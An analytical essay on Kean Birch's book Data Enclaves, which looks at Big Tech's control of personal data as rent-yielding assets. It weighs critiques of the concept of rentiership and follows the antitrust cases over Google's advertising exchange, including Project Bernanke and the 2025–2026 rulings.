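# Kean Birch's Data Enclaves and the enclosure of digital data

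## The book and what it means by a data enclave

*Data Enclaves* is a book by Kean Birch about the personal data that large technology firms hold and the power it gives them. Birch is a professor at York University in Toronto, where he directs the Institute for Technoscience & Society. His field, science and technology studies, examines how technologies and social arrangements shape each other. Palgrave Macmillan published the book in November 2023. It has 139 pages and six chapters: "Introduction", "What is Big Tech?", "The Rise of Data Rentiership", "Emerging Data Enclaves", "Monopoly, Competition, and Emergent Data" and "A New Policy Agenda for Data Governance". The book starts from a trade that most internet users make every day, giving up data about themselves for online services, often without paying any money. Birch argues that a few firms have closed off the data they gather this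 way and profit from doing so, and that governments need to rethink who may hold and use such data.

The book came near the end of *From Entrepreneurship to Rentiership?*, a York University research project that Birch led from 2018 to 2023. He and Fabian Muniesa edited *Assetization* (2020), a collection on how things as different as patents and bodily functions become investments. He turned to personal data with D.T. Cochrane and Callum Ward in *Data as asset?* (2021). That article introduced "techcraft", his word for how firms make users and their data measurable and legible as future revenue. In *Big Tech* (2021), Birch and Cochrane described four kinds of income that firms draw from their control over users and data. The book combines this work in a single argument.

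### Big Tech, assets and rents

Birch uses "Big Tech" to mean five American firms: Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google (owned by Alphabet) and Meta (formerly Facebook). In a policy briefing, *Personal Data Governance in the Big Tech Era* (2023), he identifies them by market capitalization, the total value of a firm's shares. According to Birch and Cochrane, the five made up about a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, around 2021. The five do not act as a bloc. Birch and Cochrane recall that in early 2021 Apple was planning privacy features that threatened Facebook's advertising business, and Facebook was threatening to sue.

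An asset is something that a person or firm owns or controls for the future income it should bring, even if no one ever sells it. A landlord, for example, values a rented flat for its future rent, and so does anyone who might buy it. Assetization is the process by which something becomes an asset. The introduction to *Assetization* ties the idea of an asset to "discounted future earnings". For an income that continues indefinitely, the value today is the yearly income divided by the yearly return that an investor demands. A flat that brings in €12,000 a year after costs is worth €240,000 to an investor who wants 5 per cent. If investors come to expect €15,000, the value rises to €300,000, even before any tenant pays more. Expectations alone can therefore change an asset's price, which matters for firms whose value depends on how much income investors expect from their users.

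A commodity, by contrast, is something people produce to sell. A baker can sell a loaf only once. Birch treats personal data as an asset, like the flat. When an advertiser pays Facebook to reach runners under thirty, Facebook keeps the data instead of handing over a list, and can sell the same access again the next day. *Assetization and the ‘new asset geographies’* (2024) adds that an asset is both a resource and a property. The flat is a resource because someone can live in it, and a property because the landlord can keep everyone else out.

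Economic rent is income that comes from owning or controlling an asset, rather than from producing and selling new goods or services. Only part of a tenant's monthly rent is economic rent. Some of the payment covers repairs, which are a service, but the part that reflects the flat's position beside a railway station the landlord did nothing to build is economic rent. Similarly, the holder of a drug patent can collect a fee on every pill that another company makes, because the law forbids anyone to make the drug without permission.

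Economists have used the word "rent" in different ways. Birch and Ward (2023), in *Introduction: Critical approaches to rentiership*, trace it from David Ricardo, for whom the rent of a field reflected how much more it yielded than the worst land in use, to the mid-twentieth-century definition of rent as income above opportunity cost (roughly, what the resource could earn in its next best use). Later free-market economists, among them Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger, applied the word to lobbying for government favours. In this account, rent distorts a market that would otherwise be competitive. Birch does not start from such a market, and he and Cochrane treat rents as something people must create, with contracts, technical standards and rules, before anyone can collect them.

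Rentiership is the practice of making and collecting rents in this way. For example, the owner of open ground where drivers have long parked for free might put up a barrier and a ticket machine, earning income by restricting access to land that was already there. Scholars who use the concept disagree about whether earning such income is worse than making ordinary profit. Birch and Ward report that the geographer Brett Christophers sees nothing especially wrong with rentiership compared with capitalist exploitation in general.

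### What counts as a data enclave

A data enclave is a store of data that a firm gathers through its own products and to which it alone controls access. Birch gives a version of this definition in the York University essay *There Are No Markets Anymore* (2023), which describes enclaves as "the data holdings created by the spreading of Big Tech's influence" through devices, applications, software and platforms. Those devices and platforms, along with their users, developers, contracts and standards, form the firm's ecosystem.

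Writers tend to blur the terms "ecosystem" and "enclave". Muhammad Bilal (2025), in the review *Birch K (2023) Data Enclaves*, describes enclaves as "private, controlled, and monopolized ecosystems", and Birch and Cochrane also write of services that bring users into an enclave. The two are worth keeping apart because one could exist without the other. A phone maker that ran an app store but deleted its records of what customers did there, or shared them with competitors, would have an ecosystem but no enclave. Possessing data is not enough to create an enclave either. A shop that buys a mailing list from a broker has no enclave, since the broker can sell the same list to another shop.

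Birch and Cochrane's example is a virtual-reality headset. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 and assured worried customers that they would not need a Facebook account to use its Rift headset, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Facebook reversed this in October 2020, when it began requiring anyone using an Oculus device for the first time to log in with a Facebook account, according to Voices of VR's *#938*, a podcast episode on the change. EFF reported that the rule would reach all users within two years. People who had chosen to log in through Facebook were already sharing headset data that informed its advertising, and the new rule removed that choice.

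That rule tied a buyer's activity in the headset to a Facebook account, which Facebook's terms required to be in the name she used in everyday life. The same account already held her friendships, likes and comments. Facebook could combine the new data with the old and make money from the combination, which is the step that Birch and Cochrane single out. A rival headset maker might know just as much about how its own customers played, but it could not look up their friends or the advertisements they clicked on. TechRadar's *Oculus Quest VR headsets are being held to ransom by Facebook* reported that deleting the Facebook account also deleted the owner's app purchases and achievements.

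EFF also argued that headsets that track eye movements could strengthen Facebook's hold on online advertising regardless of how well the tracking worked, because the advertising industry only had to believe that Facebook had an advantage. This argument closely fits Birch's account of assets.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Statisticians and health researchers use "data enclave" differently, to mean a secure room or remote server where approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax or patient files, without taking copies away. Those restrictions protect the people in the records and let outsiders use records they otherwise couldn't, whereas the restrictions in Birch's enclaves protect the holder's income. In both kinds, someone controls access, and some of the remedies Birch discusses, such as trusts that would hold personal data and set conditions on its use, look rather like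 the researchers' kind of enclave.

The media scholar Mark Andrejevic developed the term "digital enclosure" in the 2000s to describe interactive spaces whose operators capture the information people generate by taking part. One of his examples was a plan to give San Francisco free wireless internet, funded by advertising based on users' locations. Andrejevic's main concern is the bargain in which people submit to monitoring in order to communicate or shop. He likens them to farm workers who lost their land and could return to it only on an owner's terms. Birch shares this concern, but "enclave" draws attention to the data that accumulates afterwards and to everyone else who cannot access it, including competing firms.

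Both terms are metaphors drawn from the enclosure of common land. Over several centuries, English landowners fenced open fields and commons and ended villagers' customary rights to graze animals or gather fuel there. Birch and Ward say private owners now enclose collectively produced things in a similar way, including digital data and scientific knowledge.

The comparison with common land is limited because sheep use up the grass they eat, whereas any number of people can copy a data set and use it at once. The economist Maria Savona (2020) calls personal data "closest to a club good", meaning something that many people can enjoy together but from which an owner can still exclude others, like a subscription television channel. A villager lost her grazing when the common was enclosed, but a phone user still knows where she has been after Google records her movements. Enclosing data instead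 deprives others who could have used a copy at little extra cost, and the owner cannot justify excluding them, as a landowner might, by saying that it prevents overgrazing.

Data enclaves differ from enclosed land in two other ways that complicate any plan to open them up. Much of the data in an enclave would not exist if a firm had not built the systems to record it, whereas common land existed before it was enclosed. Bilal notes that the book itself treats data as the product of such systems and rejects the idea of "raw" data. Opening a store of personal records would also expose people's private lives, which reopening a village pasture would not.

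The concept closest to the data enclave is "surveillance capitalism", which Shoshana Zuboff describes in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff argues that firms turn records of people's behaviour into "prediction products", forecasts of what those people will do next, and sell them to businesses that want to influence it. In her account, the people being watched are harmed because they lose privacy and self-determination. In his York University essay, Birch writes that the firms have gone "far beyond" such fears, because their enclaves also contain information that buyers and sellers depend on, such as who wants a product and what they would pay for it. If he is right, the enclaves also harm those the firms have never watched, such as a newspaper that cannot tell what its advertising space is worth.

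Birch's account also differs from Zuboff's, which gives the firms a formidable power to predict. In Duke University's *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021), he, Cochrane and Ward argue that figures such as user numbers and clicks can have value for firms and investors without any proof that they change what people buy. His account requires only that investors and advertisers keep trusting the numbers.

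### The argument in six steps

The following account of Birch's case draws on the publisher's description of *Data Enclaves* and Bilal's review, with some detail from the companion pieces.

1. **Big Tech gathers personal data in enclaves.** The five firms collect data through their own products, usually under terms and conditions that users accept without realizing what they give away, and they decide who else may use the results.

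2. **Control turns the data into assets.** A record of someone's searches has little value by itself. It becomes an asset when a firm can measure it, combine it with other records, keep others away from it and expect income from it.

3. **The assets yield rents.** The firms earn by controlling access to their users and data, and they work to keep users inside their ecosystems. "Enclave rent" is the name that Birch and Cochrane give to this income.

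4. **The hoarded information is what markets need.** Competition requires buyers and sellers to know something about demand and prices. Where one firm holds that knowledge and writes the rules of exchange, Birch sees a "pseudo-market", a system that resembles a market without working like one.

5. **The same control steers innovation, including AI.** Firms that live on rents put their effort into extending control, which Birch calls "parasitic innovation". In his policy briefing he adds that their data give them a large head start in artificial intelligence, since developers need large data sets to train AI systems.

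6. **Data therefore need collective governance.** Decisions about who may collect and use personal data should belong to the public or to groups of users. Bilal lists data co-operatives, trusts and public mandates for open data among the alternatives for which the book would make room.

The first three steps build on one another, and all the later steps depend on them. The claims about markets and about innovation are more independent of each other. An enclave could give its owner a head start in AI while leaving prices working tolerably well, or it could damage a market for advertising while doing little for anyone's AI research. Facts about data cannot settle the last step, which also requires a judgement that the public has a better claim than the firms to decide what the data are for.

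## How user data become an asset that yields rent

### From a click to a share price

Birch formed the word "techcraft" from "statecraft", with the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* in mind. Scott described how governments imposed permanent surnames and drew up land registers so that officials could count and tax people. In Birch's account, technology firms make people countable as users, as Facebook does by requiring members to give their everyday names. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, presented having a single identity as a matter of integrity. According to Birch, the rule has a commercial purpose, because Facebook can charge advertisers for a particular audience only if it can connect online activity to a person.

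Suppose a woman watches cooking videos on Facebook. The app records what she watches and whether she presses the Like button, which lets Facebook count her reactions. Facebook then converts the record into standard measures. She counts as one "monthly active user" because she opened the app in the past month, and each advertisement shown on her screen is a "viewable impression", a unit that advertisers can buy. The terms of service let Facebook keep and reuse these measurements, and technical barriers stop other firms from getting them. When Birch was writing, Facebook reported its user totals to investors every three months. Investors estimated the revenue those users would generate in future years and priced the shares accordingly.

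Investors value a firm's users as they would a rented flat, by the income they expect to receive, and no one prices the record of the cooking videos. If a firm earns €10 a year after costs from each of 100 million users, an investor who wants a 5 per cent return will value it at €20 billion, or €200 per user. If the firm then reports 10 million more users and the investor expects them to be equally profitable, the value rises by €2 billion.

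According to Birch, Cochrane and Ward's summary for Duke University, Apple earns this income by locking users into its devices, Microsoft by selling subscriptions, Facebook and Google by selling access to users, and Amazon by charging fees for the use of its platform.

Investors put a price on user numbers, so false numbers can be worth money too. Birch cites estimates that bots, programs that imitate people, produce close to half of all online activity. He also describes how the British journalist Oobah Butler got a nonexistent London restaurant to the top of TripAdvisor's rankings. Birch, Cochrane and Ward expect such fakes to erode trust in the firms' user numbers over time.

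### Why the data are missing from the accounts

Birch's view that data are an asset and not a commodity fits the low prices they fetch when firms sell them. Truth on the Market's *Why Data Is Not the New Oil* (2019) called the average data set "worthless" on the open market, when a barrel of oil cost about $56. The price a broker charges for a stranger's age and gender reveals little about what Facebook can earn by combining those details with its other data. Even Meta, Facebook's owner, makes little from each user. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *There's no such thing as data*, put its free cash flow in early 2022 at 99 cents a month per daily user, which added up to a large total because Meta had billions of them.

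Data that a firm gathers itself also do not appear in its accounts. Bilal reports that Birch thinks this absence from accounting standards lets data escape public accountability. The accountant David Lyford-Smith explains in *Data as an asset* that current rules would allow firms to recognise data on a "transactional basis", meaning that a deal has to give the data a value. A firm can therefore list a data set it buys, but generally not the data it records about its own customers. Changing the rules would not be simple because, as the Bennett School (2022) noted in a policy brief, there is no agreed method for valuing data and few markets provide a price.

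For *Data as asset?*, Birch and colleagues looked for user data in what Big Tech firms tell investors. They had planned to interview people in Britain or California, but the pandemic made travel impossible, according to Cochrane in *Exploring how personal data is accounted for, governed, and valued*. Instead, they compared the firms' balance sheets with those of the 200 largest US corporations, then analysed the text of about ten years of earnings calls, in which executives present recent results and financial analysts question them.

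Among the top 200 firms, intangible assets such as patents, brands and software grew from less than 1 per cent of all assets in the early 1980s to more than 30 per cent in 2016. If data were behind this growth, Big Tech should have had a higher percentage than most, but Amazon and Google had less than 10 per cent and Facebook had 15 per cent. All three had more than doubled their share of tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, since going public. These figures are weak evidence of how much data a firm holds, because under the accounting rules a firm with an enormous store of data it had generated itself would show the same low percentage of intangibles as a firm with none.

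The earnings calls are more informative because executives and analysts can discuss things that accountants leave out. The phrase "personal data" came up fewer than a handful of times in nearly a decade. Analysts asked about "monetization", and they wanted the firms to monetize "users". Birch, Cochrane and Ward concluded that the firms turn users and their engagement into assets "rather than extending ownership and control rights over personal data per se". They add a legal reason: a firm cannot formally own personal data. It can obtain permission to use them through its terms of service, which grant that permission indefinitely and let the firm amend the contract at will.

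A word count like this can miss discussion of personal data under other names. Executives who had watched Facebook's privacy scandals had good reason to avoid the phrase "personal data" in public, and they could talk about "targeting" or "personalization" instead. Analysts had less reason to avoid the subject. Oil companies listed in the United States have to publish their reserves, and analysts ask about them. If investors thought of data as a similar reserve, some would surely have asked how much of it Google had.

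### Whether the asset is the data or the user

According to the publisher's description of Birch's book, personal data "are transformed into a valuable asset". The 2021 finding complicates this claim. Birch seems to accept both versions, since his 2023 policy briefing calls personal data a private asset and, two pages later, says that to Facebook and Google "users are assets".

The two versions are compatible if data are the means and users the result. Facebook needs records of its users' behaviour to sell access to them, much as a landlord needs keys and tenancy agreements to collect rent on a flat. Investors who ask only about revenue per user are therefore already counting whatever the records add. This would explain how the finance scholar Laura Veldkamp, in *Valuing Data as an Asset*, can write that the world's most valuable firms "are valued primarily for their data". She states this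 as the starting point for a set of valuation tools, whereas Birch and his co-authors looked at how investors talk.

Whether the asset is the records or the users matters for the book's last step, the case for collective control of data. If a government made Facebook give every rival a full copy of its records, rivals could soon earn what Facebook earns, provided the records were the asset. But if the users are the asset, people would keep opening Facebook because their friends were there, and advertisers would keep paying to reach them. The 2021 evidence favours the view that the firm's income comes from its users rather than its stored data, at least for a social network.

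### Four kinds of rent

In *Big Tech*, Birch and Cochrane start from the ecosystem that contains both data and users, so they don't have to choose between the two. They describe three ways in which controlling this ecosystem produces enclave rent.

The first source of rent is control over access to data. Other firms need an ecosystem's concentrated user records to develop products, and the ecosystem's owner can grant or refuse access. A US congressional subcommittee reported in 2020 that Facebook had selectively cut off potential competitors from its platform and its "social graph", the map of who knows whom and who likes what. Users create this map but cannot take it to another network.

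The second is lock-in, which can be legal or technical. Contracts bind users and developers to the owner's terms, and limits on interoperability (how well different firms' products work together) make it harder to leave. Birch and Cochrane observe that Spotify is deliberately harder to use on Apple's devices than Apple Music. Facebook's executives complained of a similar arrangement on their earnings call for the last quarter of 2020, naming Apple as one of their biggest competitors because its messaging service, iMessage, was "a key linchpin of their ecosystem". A family whose group chat runs on iMessage has a reason to keep buying iPhones even if Apple learns nothing from the messages.

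The third is self-preferencing, in which the owner of an ecosystem steers users to its own products. The subcommittee found that Apple used its control of the App Store to favour its own apps and exclude rivals. It also accused Amazon of using its voice assistant, Alexa, to direct shoppers to other parts of its business.

Only the first of the three depends on holding data. Apple could delete all its customer records and still make its own apps the default. "Enclave rent" therefore includes much income that a data enclave does not explain, and evidence that Apple profits from its App Store rules does not show that it profits from hoarding data.

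"Expected monopoly rent" comes from investors' belief that a firm will one day dominate its market. The belief raises the share price, which lets the firm borrow cheaply and buy competitors, and this can make the belief come true. Birch and Cochrane's main example is Amazon, but the mechanism is easier to see at Uber and Lyft. In November 2020 Californians voted to let the two firms keep treating drivers as contractors instead of employees, and their combined market value rose by about $13 billion, though neither firm had carried any more passengers. The cycle can also break, as it did at the office-rental firm WeWork. WeWork was briefly valued at more than $40 billion, and Birch (2020), in *On data rentiership in ‘Big Tech’*, was already describing it as near collapse.

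"Engagement rent" applies Ricardo's theory of land to people. Just as a fertile field yields more than a poor one, a user who logs in often and behaves predictably brings in more money than one who rarely visits. Makers of mobile games such as *Candy Crush* track which players are likely to spend money, then pay Facebook to find more like them. The media scholar David Nieborg called these players "player commodities". Birch and Cochrane prefer "player assets", because a game maker can earn from the same player repeatedly.

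"Reflexivity rent" comes from exploiting an ecosystem's rules. A platform can collect it by rewriting its own rules to take a larger share of each sale, and might also do so by exaggerating its audience, as advertisers accused Facebook of doing with its video viewing figures. Outsiders can collect it too. Birch and Cochrane include click farms, which hire people to like posts and follow links so that a client looks popular. This example strains the definition of rent, because a click farm pays workers to perform a service, however dishonest, and it is hard to name the asset that produces its income.

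### What share prices can prove

Birch and Cochrane draw part of their evidence from nine years of earnings calls, in which all five firms spoke of "ecosystems". Google was the first to use the word, Amazon used it least, and by 2020 Apple used it most. The calls show that executives thought of their businesses as connected systems and wanted investors to do the same, but they don't show how much any firm earned from the connections.

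The other is the growth in the five firms' market value up to 2019. Apple overtook Microsoft in 2010 and then grew by 18 per cent a year. From 2013, Facebook grew by 37 per cent a year, Microsoft by 27 per cent and Google by 22 per cent. Amazon grew by 45 per cent a year from 2015. The average for the 200 largest US firms was 10 per cent. The gap is large, but the method exaggerates it somewhat because Birch and Cochrane measure each firm from the year its climb began, which would make almost any successful company look exceptional.

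Birch and Cochrane say that these figures reflect what investors thought of each firm's prospects. A share price rises when investors expect more income or accept a lower return on their money. The expected income might come from locked-in users, but it might also come from a better search engine or cheaper computing. Because a price combines all of these, it can show that investors expected Big Tech to earn a great deal, but not how much of that would be rent.

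Baines and Hager (2024), in *Rentiership and intellectual monopoly in contemporary capitalism*, review theories of rent from Adam Smith onwards and conclude that none allows a researcher to separate rent from other profit in a company's accounts. They propose measuring instead whether a firm is becoming more of a rentier, meaning that its profit margin is rising and it is also paying shareholders more relative to what it spends on buildings and equipment. If a firm's margin rises and it puts the money into new equipment, they call this "capital expansion". They applied this scheme to US firms outside finance from 1950 to 2019 and found that the shift towards rentier behaviour had become more prominent since the 2000s.

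Big Tech could fail this test. Birch, Cochrane and Ward found the growing share of tangible assets at Amazon, Google and Facebook puzzling, but it is roughly what we would expect if the firms were expanding their capital. This evidence is not conclusive, because a firm can own many buildings and still pay out more to shareholders than it invests. The test is still more useful than share prices because it could count against the theory, whereas share prices would have risen under almost any explanation of the firms' success.

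### Gilbert's objection

The most direct challenge to Birch's use of "rent", *Can rentier capitalism explain big tech?* (Gilbert, 2021), predates the book. It responds to *The problem of innovation in technoscientific capitalism* (Birch, Chiappetta and Artyushina, 2020), which described Big Tech's business as "data rentiership". Sam Gilbert, a researcher affiliated with the Bennett Institute in Cambridge, draws on Brett Christophers and other writers to set four conditions for being a rentier. A rentier controls a scarce resource, charges arbitrary prices for it, has users who cannot go elsewhere, and causes moral or economic harm. Thames Water, which supplies London through pipes that no competitor can duplicate, is one of Christophers' examples.

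Gilbert accepts that app stores meet all four conditions. In 2021 a developer who wanted to reach phone users had to go through Apple or Google, which usually took 30 per cent of the app's revenue and sometimes 15. He argues that Facebook's advertising business does not meet the conditions, because advertising space is abundant. When Facebook's prices rose from 2014 onwards, he moved part of his company's marketing budget to Google, television and direct mail, whereas Thames Water's customers have no such alternatives when its prices rise.

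He then considers the possibility that Facebook's users are the ones paying rent, in the form of data, because no other network would let them reach as many of their friends. He says this argument depends on accepting that data are a resource like oil or gold, which he does not accept, though he gives no reasons. Others who reject the comparison point out that using data does not use them up, and that data sets are not interchangeable the way barrels of oil are. Truth on the Market adds that each new batch of similar data improves a firm's predictions by less than the last.

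These are good reasons to drop the comparison with oil, but Birch does not rely on it. In his 2023 briefing, he doubts that personal data are the "new oil" and calls them "more ambiguous and fluid". Gilbert's evidence about advertising is the more serious problem, because it concerns the people who pay Facebook.

### Rents without natural scarcity

Birch's work with Ward offers a reply to the point about scarcity, because it traces rent to an asset's "constructed degree of scarcity or quality". On this view, data can yield rent even though they are easy to copy, since passwords, contracts and incompatible software can make them scarce to everyone except the holder. Gilbert's example of the App Store supports Birch here, because Gilbert counts its commission as rent even though the limit on where iPhone owners could download apps came from Apple's rules rather than from any natural scarcity.

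One reply to the point about advertising rests on the word "quality". In Ricardo's theory, landowners compete with one another and none can set the price of wheat, yet owners of better fields still collect rent. Facebook could likewise face plenty of competition for advertisers and still earn more per advertisement than a weaker rival because it knows its users better. Gilbert's decision to move his budget shows that Facebook could not charge whatever it liked, but Facebook may still have earned rent in Ricardo's sense.

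One problem with this defence is that a popular café with an unusually good cook also earns more than its weakest competitor. If every such advantage yields rent, most successful businesses are rentiers. Birch's definition in his 2020 essay allows this, since it covers assets whose value depends on "inherent or artificial scarcity, productivity, or quality". Baines and Hager raise a similar problem for the narrower definition that Gilbert borrows. All private property is scarce in the sense that its owner can exclude others, and almost all competition is limited to some degree, so neither scarcity nor limited competition clearly distinguishes rent from other income.

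The sociologist Andrew Sayer, whom Baines and Hager quote, replies that there are still clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary. This is reasonable, but anyone using the concept must then say which cases are clear and why. In a 2022 article, Birch, Ward and Eliot Tretter decline to use rentiership to distinguish good revenue from bad. That position would be consistent on its own, but Birch's book also calls Big Tech's innovation "parasitic", which is a judgement about bad revenue. The definition cannot support that judgement, because it fits the café as well as the App Store.

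The definition of constructed rent is therefore too broad for any evidence to refute. Evidence can still refute claims about particular firms if the people making them say in advance what would happen without the firm's control. Suppose a regulator required Apple to allow other app stores. If commissions fell sharply while developers and Apple went on producing apps and phones as before, much of the old commission was rent. If commissions stayed the same because developers preferred Apple's service, that would count against the claim. An equivalent test for Facebook would have to let people leave without losing touch with their friends, because users would stay if Facebook only shared its data.

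## Google's advertising exchange and the claim that markets have ended

On page 120 of *Data Enclaves*, Birch writes that "there are no markets anymore". He means that pseudo-markets run by a few firms have replaced markets, though people still buy and sell. He had already used the phrase as the title of his York University essay of February 2023, which makes the argument and applies it to a lawsuit against Google.

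### Hayek's prices

Birch takes his idea of a market from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy because the necessary facts are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". Millions of people each know a little about what they need and can make, and prices pass that knowledge on. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and factories use less of it without needing to know why.

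According to Birch, Big Tech has broken this system in two ways. The firms hoard knowledge in their enclaves instead of letting prices spread it, and they design the exchanges on which other people trade. Economists have designed markets for decades, such as government auctions of radio frequencies to phone companies. Birch cites work by Salomé Viljoen, Jake Goldenfein and Lee McGuigan on how firms with enough data and computing power can automate such design, and he argues that Big Tech uses it to make money.

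Hoarding information would not by itself end the kind of market Hayek describes. In his example, tin buyers know nothing about the mine or one another, but the market works because the price responds to what they do. Birch writes that market information should be "transparent and truthful to ensure competition", which is closer to the textbook model of perfect competition, in which everyone knows every price and product, than to Hayek. A shopkeeper who knows her customers better than her competitors do has an advantage, but prices still carry information as long as they reflect what people are willing to pay.

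A market can be designed and still be a market, since someone has to write the rules of any organised exchange. Birch says government-designed markets have had mixed results, from large revenues for British mobile licences to serious problems with Californian electricity. Design is more dangerous when the designer also trades on the exchange and can change the rules without telling anyone. The Texas Attorney General says Google is in this position in online advertising, because it controls the publishers' side, the advertisers' side and the exchange between them. Google takes 19 to 22 per cent of each transaction, which the Attorney General compares to the New York Stock Exchange charging $22,000 on a $100,000 trade.

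### Project Bernanke

When someone opens a newspaper's web page, software auctions the advertising space just before the page loads. The newspaper manages its space with a program called an ad server, such as Google's DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). Advertisers bid through buying tools such as Google Ads, and an ad exchange, such as Google's AdX, collects the bids and picks a winner.

Texas and other states sued Google over this business in 2020. They allege that in 2013 Google started a secret programme, Project Bernanke, which changed how AdX's auctions worked. Google had told its customers that AdX ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

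The economist William Vickrey showed that under this rule, buyers do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose some advertising space is worth $19 to a bookseller. If she bids $17 and a rival bids $18, she loses space she could have bought for $18. If she bids $21 and a rival bids $20, she wins but pays a dollar more than the space is worth to her. In other cases, a false bid makes no difference, because her own bid never sets the price she pays. In a first-price auction, the buyer pays what she bid, as the complaint explains in a passage that Techdirt (2022) quotes. Bidding $19 would leave the bookseller no gain, so she would have to guess how much lower she could bid and still win.

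Birch reproduces an example from the states' complaint in which three advertisers bid $19, $18 and $9 for the same space. The two highest bids come through Google Ads and the $9 bid through another company's tool. In a second-price auction the price is $18, Google takes a 20 per cent fee of $3.60, and the publisher receives $14.40. Under Bernanke, the states allege, AdX dropped the $18 bid, so the publisher's price fell to $9, leaving $7.20 after the fee.

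In Birch's account of the allegations, the winning advertiser still paid the second-highest bid, so Google would have collected $18 and passed on $7.20, keeping an extra $7.20 on top of its usual $3.60. The states say Google put the extra money into a pool. Carrier Management (2021) reported their claim that Google then used the pool to raise only bids made through Google Ads.

Suppose in a later auction a Google Ads customer bids $10 and a customer of another tool bids $12. Adding $3 from the pool raises the Google Ads bid to $13, which wins at a price of $12. The customer pays $10 and the other $2 comes from the pool. The publisher does better in this auction, since the price would otherwise have been $10. The other tool loses a sale it should have won, and its customers have a reason to move to Google Ads. The cost to publishers as a group would depend on how much of the pool came back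 to them in this way. According to Birch, the states put the loss at up to 40 per cent of publishers' revenue.

Google responded that the states had misunderstood the programme and that their suit was "riddled with inaccuracies", according to ChannelNews' *Texas Files Updated Antitrust Suit Against Google*.

If the allegations are true, Bernanke did the kind of damage that would support Birch's argument. If the two Google Ads customers had doubled their bids to $38 and $36, the publisher would still have received $7.20 and would not have known that demand for her space had risen. The secrecy also mattered. The publisher had no reason to set a minimum price if she believed that the $18 bid was setting her price. If she had known about the dropped bids, she could have set a minimum of $15 and received $12 after the fee.

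The case is weaker evidence about stores of personal data. AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed On Project Bernanke And Jedi Blue* described Bernanke as a programme that used information from publishers' ad servers to strengthen Google's own buying tools. Competitors could not see that information, so it fits the definition of a data enclave, but it was about auctions, not readers. A firm that knew nothing about the readers could have dropped the $18 bid just as easily if it ran both the exchange and the main buying tool.

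### What the courts have decided

The states also alleged that Google and Facebook colluded through a secret agreement called Jedi Blue, under which Google gave Facebook advantages in its auctions and Facebook dropped its plans to adopt a competing technology. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in New York dismissed this claim in September 2022. He found "nothing inexplicable or suspicious" about the firms' reasons for the deal, according to Courthouse News. A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had expressed doubts about the same allegation in a suit against Meta, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge doubts anticompetitive deal but lets $67.8B antitrust suit go ahead* (2022). Birch's essay came out five months after Castel's ruling, but it presents the collusion as one of the lawsuit's two critical allegations and does not mention the dismissal.

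Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Face States’ Claims in Ad Tech Antitrust Suit* (2022) reported that Castel let most of the suit continue, including, according to The Verge, the claims about Bernanke. In June 2023, a judicial panel sent the states' case back to Texas under a new law on state antitrust suits (Castel, 2025, *In Re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*). There the State of Texas (2024) and its allies argued that Bernanke broke state laws against deceptive trade practices.

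A Texas judge ruled in June 2025 that a jury would hear the deceptive-practice claims of 15 states and the state antitrust claims of a dozen, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). He left federal antitrust liability and any damages for the court to decide, Koenig (2025) reported in *Texas Jury To Decide Google Ad Tech Liability, Not Damages*. A month later the court postponed the trial until the US Justice Department's similar case in Virginia reached a final judgment. The postponement was still the latest entry in Law360's running list of the case's developments, *The State Of Texas, et al V Google, LLC*, in August 2026. No jury has yet heard the states' account of Bernanke. Other companies are making the same accusation, and the advertising firm PubMatic argues in its *Amended Complaint* (2026) that Google fraudulently concealed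 the programme.

The Virginia case has gone much further. The Justice Department and a group of states filed it in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema heard 39 witnesses in person during a three-week trial. In April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the worldwide markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its products in the two markets together. She rejected a claim about the networks that advertisers use because the government had not proved that they formed a separate market. She found that AdX had kept its 20 per cent fee for more than a decade, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*. She also cited an estimate that Google's ad server handled 91 per cent of the advertisements served by such programs worldwide in 2022.

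She also found that Google had manipulated auctions to favour its own business. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, lists some of the policies involved, including "Last Look", which let AdX see the best price from competing exchanges before making its own offer, and "Unified Pricing Rules", which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other buyers. Last Look supports Birch better than Bernanke does, because it rests on a judge's findings after a trial and because Google's advantage came directly from seeing what others could not.

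When Brinkema decided on the remedy in September 2026, she refused the government's request to make Google sell AdX and eventually its ad server. According to Montoya, she thought a break-up would be too complex, and that sharing data and making Google's products work with those of its competitors would achieve the same result. She also took into account that AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web.

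Google must instead connect AdX and its ad server to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers collect bids from several exchanges, and AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. Brinkema refused to make Google publish the code that picks the auction winner (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The government had requested a fifteen-year order, but hers will last six.

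Government lawyers had warned the judge that Google could go on manipulating its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect" (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). The European Commission similarly says that only selling part of Google's services would fix the same conduct (Constantin, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, 2026).

Publishers are also seeking damages from Google in New York. Castel ruled in October 2025 that Google could not reargue much of what Brinkema had already decided. A year later he allowed the owners of *USA Today* and the *Daily Mail*, and a group of about 5,000 other publishers, to ask juries for more than $3.2 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). Google has since tried to pause the New York trial. The publishers argue that Google's appeal in the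 Virginia case is no reason to wait, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

### A monopolised market or none

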